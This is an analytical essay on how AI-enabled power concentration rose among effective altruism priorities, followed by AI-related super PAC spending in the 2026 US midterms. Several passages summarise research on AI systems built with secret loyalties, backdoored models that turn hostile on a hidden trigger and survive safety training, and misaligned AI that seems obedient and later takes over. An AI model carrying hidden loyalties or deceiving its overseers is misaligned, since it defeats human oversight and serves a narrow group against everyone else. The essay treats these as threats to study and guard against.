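In October 2024, 80,000 Hours still rated the danger of a permanent AI-backed dictatorship "sometimes recommended", below its main priorities. By December 2025 it had renamed the danger, raised it to its highest rating and given a new account of how it might happen. Most of that account came from three works published between January and April 2025, which argued against the reasons for expecting such a regime to fall.

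### Rulers who no longer need people

In 2024, 80,000 Hours argued that resistance, war or the dictator's death tends to end dictatorships within a few decades. The reply in 2025 was that rulers in the past always needed other people, and that AI could remove that need.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies serve people fairly well mainly because they can't function without people. A state needs taxpayers, so it gains by educating its citizens. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may be a stronger check on rulers than elections are.

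AI could weaken the state's dependence on its citizens in several ways. If AI companies supply most of the tax revenue, governments no longer earn back what they spend on schools. Automated police do not refuse orders, and good enough surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it starts. A country that keeps humans in charge of every military decision risks losing to one that doesn't, so each government has its own reason to hand more decisions to AI. The 2024 calculation included a step for the chance that somebody would try to rule permanently, but all of this could happen without anyone planning it.

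Kulveit and colleagues mostly fear that people will lose power to the AI systems themselves. But people's loss of leverage would also help any small group that kept control of those systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is true, and if progress stalled, governments would still need people.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. Countries that depend on oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, partly because a government funded by those resources gains little from building schools. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have even less reason to invest in people, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its oil will eventually run out.

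Drago and Laine's own example shows that the link is loose. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote political scientists who think rulers' policies depend on how they judge the threats to their rule. If so, the comparison is more worrying for AI, since a ruler with an army of obedient machines would have little to fear from the public.

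Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how people could deliberately use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The chief executive of an AI company could order its systems to build a secret loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to later generations until some of these systems were running an army. A few insiders could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into the military's robots.

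Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run one to ten billion copies of an AI as capable as a human expert, if AI has become as efficient as the brain by then. Each copy could run around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person works, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

A coup needs far fewer people. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Such small groups win when everyone else hesitates, and an AI that is good at strategy and propaganda could help prolong that hesitation.

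This argument is relevant to the last step of the 2024 calculation, the 5% chance of success, which assumed in part that the rest of the world would resist. In Forethought's scenarios, the people seizing power start inside the country that leads in AI, where foreign governments can do least to stop them, and the AI systems secretly loyal to them may give no warning. The argument also adds elected leaders of established democracies and heads of AI companies to the people who might seize power, alongside dictators.

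Forethought also responds to the view that misalignment comes first. Someone could stage a coup with AI that only seemed obedient, and might stay in power until the AI took over. This weakens the case for leaving coups until later only slightly, because the misaligned AI would still take over in the end.

Of these mechanisms, secret loyalties have the most experimental support. Researchers at Anthropic trained models that behaved normally until a hidden trigger made them hostile, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. The hidden objectives researchers have planted so far are basic and easy to detect. The rest of the case relies on analogy and extrapolation, as does much of the case for worrying about misalignment.

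### How a small lead could grow

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a reason to think that one country or company could pull far ahead. If two economies both grow by a steady 10% a year, one that starts 25% larger stays 25% larger. But if AI makes growth itself speed up, a lead can widen even when both economies are on the same path. Suppose that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that an economy of 100 grows at a rate of 10% a year and an economy of 80 at 8%:

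| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 200 | 133 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 500 | 222 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 286 | 3.5 |

The follower is always two and a half years behind the leader, and this delay matters more over time. No real economy could keep this up, since the formula makes the leader infinitely rich in year 10. A follower can also buy or copy technology. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would probably have to start with more than half of the world's output, give up some of its trade and stop its technology from leaking. No country now produces much more than a quarter of the world's output.

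### A new name near the top of the list

80,000 Hours acted quickly. Fenwick (2025), in *AI-enabled power grabs*, summarised the danger on 24 April, nine days after Forethought's paper came out, and based the article largely on that paper. In June the organisation revised its whole ranking, and later versions moved the problem higher still:

| Date | Label | 80,000 Hours' rating | People it knew were working on it |
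|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stable totalitarianism | Sometimes recommended | Nobody full-time |
| October 2024 | Stable totalitarianism | Sometimes recommended | Nobody exclusively |
| June 2025 | AI-enabled power grabs | Near the top | No figure, "neglected" |
| December 2025 | Extreme power concentration | Highest priority | A few dozen, fewer full-time |
| 2026 | AI-enabled concentration of power | Second, nearly tied with first | Tens |

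80,000 Hours wrote in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* that it had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but that its article on the subject had mainly concerned AI with goals of its own. It was unsure how likely or severe power grabs would be, but because so few people worked on them, it thought that joining this work might be even more important than working on AI takeover.

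Effective altruists had sometimes avoided political subjects because many people already worked on them, whereas 80,000 Hours cited the small number of people working on AI-enabled power grabs as a reason to work on the problem. Neglectedness cannot explain why the ranking changed, though, because the organisation had already called the problem highly neglected in 2022 and 2024. By 2025 slightly more people were working on it, which by itself should have lowered its rank.

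80,000 Hours had changed its judgement of the danger. It had published a probability when it ranked the problem low, but gave none when it ranked the problem high. Part of the rise also came from a wider definition. The new label includes small groups that gain dangerous amounts of control without creating a totalitarian state, which makes the danger more likely. The broader definition is also more sensible, because a president who ruled alone for thirty years with an AI army would do terrible harm even if the regime then fell.

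In December, 80,000 Hours replaced Fenwick's short article with a long one by Hadshar, *Extreme power concentration*. She added two ways, besides power grabs, that power could become concentrated. A company or country could become so rich that it can ignore existing institutions. Or most people could become unable to work out what is happening in time to resist it, perhaps because the AI systems that advise them favour the companies that made them. Hadshar calls this second route epistemic interference and considers it the least studied part of the problem.

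Hadshar followed 80,000 Hours' usual standard and counted only people whose work targets the AI version of the problem, so her figure is comparable to the one for alignment. As of September 2025 she knew of only one public grant round, though more money was available privately.

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving commented on the article that the risk of AI-enabled power grabs seemed at least as great as that of AI takeover. Of the communities' historical focus on misalignment, the grantmaker wrote, "I'm not sure if that choice has held up." The grantmaker invited people with plans in the area to apply to their team for funding to change careers, and hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027. This was one employee's opinion, but Coefficient Giving was the field's largest funder.

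The field did not grow that fast, and the counts made in 2026 were no higher. But by then Longview Philanthropy, another funder of AI safety, had issued its own request for proposals, and researchers had written an agenda for studying secret loyalties.

The near-tie at the top of the list is odd if one takes the organisation's formula literally. With 40 people working on power concentration and 1,000 on misalignment, power concentration is 25 times as neglected. For the two problems to come out level, it would have to score 25 times lower on importance and tractability combined. Hadshar's advice suggests that the difference is in tractability. She wrote that most people should keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly yet, because nobody knew what would help and clumsy efforts could backfire.

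These endorsements are also less independent than they look. Hadshar co-wrote the coups paper and worked for Forethought. MacAskill, who set up Forethought, also co-founded 80,000 Hours. One small circle made the arguments and then revised the movement's best-known list to reflect them, much as had happened with misalignment twenty years earlier.

### Might some concentration be safer?

The main objection to the new priority, which Hadshar set out herself, is that letting many people have very powerful AI may be dangerous too. A developer with no rivals would have no reason to skimp on safety, a single dominant country would have nobody to fight a major war against, and fewer people could use AI to build a biological weapon.

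One reader of her article took this further. If superhuman AI makes new weapons of mass destruction easy to design, the reader argued, defenders would need an answer to every such weapon before anyone released the AI, because nobody can recall a model once it is out. Deterrence works between a few governments but would fail among thousands of groups, some of them willing to die. The reader concluded that somebody must restrict the most powerful systems and be strong enough to enforce the restriction, and so thought it more useful to ask how a whole electorate could share control of a few AI systems, for example by having Congress vote on their goals.

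This is the best argument against spreading AI as widely as possible. It does not show that a few people should control AI, because many people could share in governing a small number of powerful systems. Forethought recommends avoiding a single central AI project unless other risks make one necessary, and building safeguards against coups into any such project. Drago and Laine want to harden the world against attacks, partly so that nobody can use them to justify centralising control.

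Hadshar also replied that the struggle to become the one dominant power could itself lead to reckless racing. Some measures would help with both dangers. For instance, audits for hidden goals could catch an AI that is secretly loyal to an executive as well as one with goals of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated nor widely spread AI as automatically safe, and argues that the outcome depends on who can hold the controllers to account. The disagreement is mostly about whether defences can keep up with cheap new weapons, which nobody knows.

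Another reader complained that Hadshar had left out the simplest remedy, a ban on superhuman AI until people know how to make it safe. The reply was that power might become dangerously concentrated before AI is superhuman, so a ban would have to start earlier.

### MacAskill's diagnosis

In October 2025, between the two versions of the article, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) urged the people who coordinate the effective altruism movement to adopt a new mission of helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do almost any mental task as well as an expert. MacAskill added human coups, preserving democracy, gradual disempowerment and several other causes to the traditional ones. He suggested that areas outside the traditional causes should make up at least 30% of what the movement teaches, and that about 15% of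 its people should work on them, rising to 30% or more.

He gave mostly non-political reasons why so few people had moved into these areas. AI safety had fellowships to train newcomers, and some companies would pay a beginner about $1 million a year, including shares. A public campaigner earns far less and, as he put it, gets "a lot more hate". Very few people were still asking which causes the movement should take up, because everyone was busy with their existing ones.

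Some leaders wanted the movement to be "principles-first", committed to doing the most good and not to any particular cause. MacAskill agreed, but worried that in practice people were keeping the existing list of causes out of habit and using the phrase to justify it.

He also complained that since the collapse of FTX, people in the movement had adopted a "PR mentality", asking what was good for its brand before asking what was true and underappreciated. He thought this had failed even as public relations, and that the movement was free to speak plainly because it would be controversial whatever it did. Like the donors' caution, this mentality came too late to explain the field's earlier priorities.

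MacAskill admitted that anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely will find his main arguments weak. He said he was unusually interested in the other areas, but that several people more worried about takeover agreed with him to some degree.

### Why 2025?

80,000 Hours attributed the change to progress in AI, which had brought more issues into view, and to the possibility that AGI would arrive by 2030. The median estimate of the time until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had fallen from 50 years in 2020 to about five.

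Shorter AGI forecasts are a good reason to prioritize AI over other causes, but a weaker reason to move power concentration up relative to misalignment, because they bring both dangers closer. MacAskill conceded that work on his new areas is less valuable if AGI is only about three years away. But short forecasts make the danger of concentrated power less abstract. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 rather than 2060 can wonder about people who already hold office or run AI companies, instead of having to imagine an unknown tyrant.

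The arguments were also less new than their reception suggests. Dafoe had already made the point about soldiers and autonomous weapons in 2018. The 2025 paper added the idea of secret loyalties, a detailed account of how a coup might unfold in a democracy, and a list of safeguards that companies and governments could adopt. The list probably mattered a great deal, because the lack of practical steps to take had counted against the subject since Karnofsky's assessments.

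The rival explanation is that American politics made the subject hard to avoid. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, and within weeks his administration was dismissing large numbers of federal workers with the help of Elon Musk, who owned an AI company. In one scenario that Forethought published that April, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put presidential orders first. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts let the president go ahead.

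The dates are evidence that the idea did not come from politics. 80,000 Hours recorded its long interview with Davidson about AI-enabled coups on inauguration day, before the new administration had done anything. Kulveit and colleagues also published in January, and several of them worked outside the United States, in Prague, Toronto or Montreal. The election result was known by then, but 80,000 Hours had already raised its estimate of the risk of stable totalitarianism a hundredfold by 29 October 2024, a week before the election. The Future of Life Institute had also offered its grants in 2024.

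Interest was therefore rising before Trump won. Events after his win may still explain why readers accepted the arguments so readily, and why a problem that had moved slowly for a decade reached the top of the list within a year. The published reasons can't settle this, because writers trying to be nonpartisan would leave their feelings about a president out of a paper even if those feelings had prompted it.

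### Warnings without names

The new work avoids partisanship in the same way. Forethought proposes that government AI "should not serve partisan interests" and does not name the popular president or the president's party. It appeals to powerful people with the "veil of ignorance", philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing what position you will occupy. A leader who does not know who will control the best AI in ten years has good reason to want limits on whoever does.

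Hadshar's main scenario features two invented companies, Apex AI and Paradox AI, and she says she has no real ones in mind. Apex wins seats on a government council that oversees American AI, and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger between the companies, the council's economic models predict collapse and victory for China, and the attempt fails. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to. The villains are businesspeople and the president loses, so neither political party has much reason to take offence.

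Hadshar's reasons for caution are practical. Publicity could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or convince factions that their rivals are about to do so and that they should move first. A similar fear had led Yudkowsky to discourage the question of who would control AI, but Hadshar wants more people to think about it and advises them to choose their words carefully. She notes that "power grabs" sounds "spicier" than "power concentration". The article's title had changed from the first term to the second, though "power concentration" also fits its wider subject better.

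This wording lets people of any party take up the work. In a footnote, Hadshar calls the line between the erosion of a democracy and a coup by its own leader "blurry and political", and avoids drawing it by covering every scenario that ends with a small group in control. Many readers will want to know whether a particular government is already heading toward that outcome, but they have to judge for themselves.

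## 2025–2026: whether AI safety should take sides in elections

In 2025, researchers could still warn about AI and power without naming a politician. That August, OpenAI's president and investors in the company began paying for a campaign to elect members of Congress who would regulate AI lightly. Within months, people who wanted stricter rules had set up a rival campaign. Effective altruists had often said that elections already drew too much money for their own donations to matter, but these campaigns were about AI, a subject they worked on, and some effective altruists donated to one side.

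### Who paid

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Three networks matter most for the 2026 midterms, the congressional elections halfway through Donald Trump's term:

| Network | What it wants | Known backers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife |
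| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic, $20 million to the network's nonprofit; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger regulation | Tech workers, union members and AI safety researchers |

Leading the Future started with around $100 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Anthropic stipulated that its $20 million gift to a nonprofit could not pay for elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The gift can still increase campaign spending, because a nonprofit that uses it for other work can put more of its remaining money into campaigns.

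Both of the larger networks, Public First and Leading the Future, have one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. A former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one run Public First's two arms, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the spending. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First promised $15 million to a dozen Republican members of Congress. Public First also ran advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, because he seemed to oppose overriding state AI laws. Leading the Future, which wants to override those laws, also funded a committee supporting him.

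Guardrails Alliance came closer to picking a party. Two Democratic operatives founded it in June 2026, and its director, Shaunna Thomas, told Axios that AI was an issue for Democrats to step into "boldly". It also opposed some Democrats, and other Democrats complained that this could help elect Republicans.

Effective altruists were among the donors, though nobody has counted how many. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on races in both parties. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Another donor, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. He gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously. He had watched the cryptocurrency industry frighten candidates in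 2024 and did not want AI companies to do the same.

He thought that if only one side of an argument had money, politicians would stop making the other side's case. This differs from the reason effective altruists had usually rejected, which was that one party would govern better.

### One primary in New York

The biggest fight was over the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher.

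Sledge's slightly lower count puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. If the contest formula had held, Bores's side would have won about 65% of the time. This is only one race, but it resembles Carrick Flynn's defeat in Oregon, where outside money also failed to elect a candidate favoured by people worried about catastrophic risks.

Some of the advertisements used effective altruism's history against Bores. In 2022, before FTX collapsed, a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried had spent $100,000 helping elect Bores to the state legislature. According to News Times (2026), one advertisement cited that support and asked viewers whether this was who should be shaping AI safety for their children.

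The result mattered less for policy than the spending suggests. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, so the two networks spent over $20 million to influence which supporter of the same law would go to Congress. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the super PACs mostly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

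A candidate could conclude from this spending that writing an AI law brings $8 million of attacks, or that it brings $15 million of help. By CNBC's count, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, and so had every candidate Public First had supported except Bores. These records are weak evidence that the spending worked, because committees that want influence back people who are going to win anyway.

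### The general election

After the primaries the networks grew cautious. Just before the November vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists how those races turned out. These are some of the ones with AI money in them:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
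| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future's network for Darline Graham, Republican | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers, Republican | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
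| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary | Won |

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Their victory explains the results in the table better than the candidates' views on AI do. Most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network had backed them. Public First's side won in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, and lost in Alabama, where it supported one.

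Supporters of regulation still did well. Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres, won all six races it entered, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Because more voters named corruption and the cost of living, they think it unclear how much AI affected the results. Their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, favours regulation, which makes their caution more credible.

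Public First gave to both parties, but its methods still drew suspicion. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* links to an investigation that found the group had hidden its support for a Colorado Democrat behind a Latino-focused committee. Voters may forgive hidden spending less readily than open spending on an unpopular cause, and suspicion could spread to uninvolved safety groups.

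### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The movement's neutrality did not stop the government from treating it as an enemy. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (Forlini 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). In mid-September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development, his department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". One of his under secretaries called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

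A Trump political adviser then wrote a memo that circulated in the White House, which Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The memo casts effective altruism as a fringe group that puts foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families, and names Amodei as one of its builders. Amodei says he is not a member, and Anthropic has been distancing itself from the movement. He did have a connection to it, having advised the donor Open Philanthropy on AI risk around 2015, but that is far from founding the movement.

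These attacks complicate the arguments on both sides. Movement organisations had avoided endorsing candidates for more than a decade, but the administration attacked them anyway because people associated with the movement wanted to regulate AI, which an organisation can want without supporting a party. Good Ventures had also stopped funding work on shrimp welfare two years earlier, yet the memo still mentioned shrimp.

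But the memo's author would have had less to use against effective altruists if they really had no political leaning. Forlini points out that most members lean left and that some have argued for open borders. Moskovitz's donations to Democrats were also public. It is therefore unclear from the attacks whether the norm failed or too few people followed it. The attacks didn't come only from Republicans. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are crazy and dangerous.

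### Whether voters divide by party

Politicians had begun to divide over AI safety by late 2026, but concern among voters crossed party lines. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. If half the country leaned towards each party, at least 26% of Republicans would have to share that view even if every Democrat did. If 80% of Democrats shared it, so would 46% of Republicans.

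Other evidence suggests that the true gap is much smaller than the calculated maximum. Curi describes opposition to data centres in both Republican and Democratic districts. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won in June after defying the White House on AI safety, according to an Axios story reprinted by the advocacy group Encode. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an "AI bill of rights", which did not pass.

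Voters who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI may want different things done about it, since one may fear losing a job, another may fear extinction and a third may object to a data centre next door. Their agreement could also break down, because party leaders can influence what their voters think of an issue. The White House had been trying to do so for only a few weeks when Forlini wrote, and by then worry about AI seemed to have grown.

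### What silence costs

A member who writes about AI-enabled power grabs argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the nonpartisan norm does more harm than people realise. The member thought individual politicians were probably the most important people in AI governance, yet the community hardly discussed them in public. According to the post, members therefore took politics less seriously than they should, research that depended on the political situation did not happen, and the community understood the American government poorly. The post added that prominent people did discuss politics, but in private.

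The member, like Critch, partly blamed the phrase "politics is the mind-killer". The member thought the law was less of an obstacle than people assumed, because advocacy groups often pair a charity with a second organisation that is allowed to campaign. But the member did not want the movement to join a party. They thought most of the community should stay largely nonpartisan, while a few people should analyse politics and act on it without claiming to speak for everyone else.

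Some commenters on the essay argued for going further. One wrote that opposing Trump had become the most important task in the world and that nobody could consistently be both an effective altruist and a Trump supporter. Another pointed to the 2025 cuts in foreign aid. Before the election, one member had spent an hour or two estimating that a Harris presidency would mean about $16 billion more in aid over four years. By that estimate, a campaign that raised her chances by a tenth of a percentage point would have added an expected $16 million in aid.

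Readers who replied to these people applied effective altruism's usual test for choosing causes. One saw no argument that politics was neglected or tractable, and another called it "a pretty saturated field". A third noted that the movement's main funder had been among the ten biggest donors in the 2024 elections, and that this had not been enough to change the result.

"It is not neglected" is a fair reply to someone who wants to give more money to a presidential campaign, but the essay mainly asked for public analysis. The billions that Americans spend on campaigns do not pay anyone to work out how a particular president would use advanced AI. Another reader pointed out that politics is not a single cause whose crowdedness anyone can estimate. In this case, people used the reply to set aside a political subject without counting how many people worked on the question at issue, though they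 may have meant it sincerely.

One member suggested a quota to keep the forum balanced. If 80% of members favoured one party, each of the other 20% would post four times as often. Someone replied that AI, animal welfare and global health were all becoming partisan, so the quota would soon cover nearly everything.

### An asteroid and a zoning board

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) discusses which issues people should avoid if they do enter politics. Its example is an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress and raises money to deflect it, but she also keeps posting about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to wonder how real the asteroid is.

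The essay separates "load-bearing" politics, such as treaties and rules on computing power, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It argues that AI safety can't avoid the first kind, and that the second wastes credibility the whole field shares. It proposes that safety organisations adopt formal neutrality, that people with more public roles say less about their other causes, and that the field find champions in both parties.

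The example behind this is climate change, which became a partisan issue even though activists appealed to everyone's interest in a habitable planet. Industries that stood to lose money spent decades painting it as a left-wing cause, and the proposed remedies resembled things the left already wanted. Activists reinforced this by taking up other left-wing causes. A critic thought this account too simple, since close to half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action. The critic expected AI safety to split nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right.

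The White House memo gives the essay some support, since its most damaging lines concern shrimp, foreigners and digital minds rather than anything the AI safety field has asked Congress for. But the essay's advice suits AI safety groups better than it suits effective altruism, which exists to compare causes and would give up much of its work if it dropped animals and foreign aid to protect the reputation of AI safety.

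Another reader thought the field had already been too wary of the left. The reader argued that people who read about AI risk online, without the left's suspicion of profit, went to work for AI companies and helped them race, when on the left they would have opposed the companies. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes it a poor ally for people who think AI is about to transform the world. The author added that Republicans would hold the presidency until at least 2028 and that several of them, including Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, were seriously worried about AI.

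The case against taking sides is the stronger one while each party holds part of the government. Democrats will soon control Congress, but a law still needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and an AI safety field aligned with the left could expect neither.

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues for nonpartisanship on principle rather than as a tactic. It cites Hegseth's attack as an example of how people stop asking whether an idea is true once they associate it with a rival tribe. It says that joining a tribe makes this worse and increases hostility between tribes, which causes suffering and raises the risk of conflict. The Center therefore advises against grand stories about the evils of capitalism or about moral decay, each of which repels half of the possible allies.

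It makes an exception for views that nobody should tolerate, such as those of fanatics bent on domination. This exception hardly matters for most causes, but people bent on domination are the whole subject of power concentration, and each party's supporters can name a leader of the other party who they think fits the description.

### Fifty dollars and a career

Some members worried about small personal donations to candidates. American campaign donations can become public, so a researcher who gives a candidate $50 may miss out on a government job years later when the other party is hiring. If there are about 20,000 effective altruists, ten times as many as answered the 2024 survey, and each gave $50, they would raise $1 million, a fifteenth of what Public First spent on Bores alone.

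Suppose a record of donations lowers someone's chance of getting a government post by one percentage point, and that the post would do as much good as $100,000 given to an advocacy group. The record then costs $1,000. One member who advised larger donors thought that the best political gifts did about five times as much good as gifts to the best advocacy groups. Moving a dollar from the second to the first would then gain the equivalent of four dollars:

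| Donation | Gain from giving politically | Cost of the record | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $200 | $1,000 | −$800 |
| $250 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $20,000 | $80,000 | $1,000 | $79,000 |

The first two figures are invented and the third is one person's guess, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The harm to a donor's chances of working in government stays about the same however much they give, while the benefit grows with the gift. People who want to work in government should therefore usually give nothing, while rich people who don't need such jobs should give a lot. If members follow this reasoning, a few large donors will decide what the movement's politics looks like, as Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz did before.

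### Whose power?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that AI safety now needed people who think carefully about society and politics. He believed the left wing of the field worried too little about concentrated power. Many of the people he knew who worked on AI governance inside the government feared concentrated power less than anarchy, a world in which too many people could do harm with AI. He also thought insiders would find it hard to resist the growth of the state.

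Ngo's critics replied that he had overlooked how the left talks about power. The American left had been campaigning to break up large companies, and the stated purpose of antitrust law is to prevent private concentrations of power. People on the left also distrusted Palantir, a company that sells data analysis to the military, and saw Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration as an attempt to take personal control of the federal bureaucracy. Another reader reported seeing concern about concentrated power in almost every left-leaning forum, including among people who thought little of AI's abilities. Ngo partly agreed and admitted that he could not tell whether the administration was resisting state power, seizing it for itself or "just flailing".

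The left and the right both fear concentrated power but tend to expect it from different people. The left will recognise Musk in a story about an AI company capturing the government, while the right may recognise Amodei. A story about a president with an army of AI soldiers will mostly make people think of presidents they dislike. Michigan Public reports that people across the political divide criticise the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies.

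The discussion of Ngo's argument also shows that people on the forum can talk about politics without losing their minds. Some readers thought he was simply promoting the pro-technology right. One feared that the cash prizes he planned for research would pay people to agree with him, and Ngo accepted that this was fair and held the prizes back. Another challenged his use of the gap in economic growth between America, at 55% from 2000 to 2022, and the European Union, at 35%. America's population grew about 20% in that time and the EU's about 5%, and with the EU's population growth America would have reached

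1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36

or 36%. Other readers then produced figures showing that European productivity had fallen behind after all, and the challenger rewrote part of the comment. One reader wondered whether it had changed more minds than any other comment in the forum's history. The subject was whether regulation makes countries poor, about as partisan a question as economics offers.

One good thread doesn't show that the norm is wrong, and it may have gone well because the norm had kept the forum calm. But it weakens the argument that power should stay off the agenda because people can't discuss it sensibly.

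Researchers can make a lot of progress without taking a side if they write rules that bind whoever is in charge. An audit for secret loyalties catches an AI that serves a Democratic executive as easily as one that serves a Republican president. This work would also be essential by the standard of the essay about the asteroid, which lists preventing the disempowerment of humanity among the aims of AI safety.

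Neutral wording helps less once someone asks whether a particular leader is already abusing AI. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, so any bill to limit a president's use of AI will look like an attack on Trump, however carefully its sponsors phrase it. They could delay the limits until January 2029, since nobody knows which party will hold the presidency then. That would let members of both parties vote for the limits out of self-interest, but the limits would not cover the next two years.
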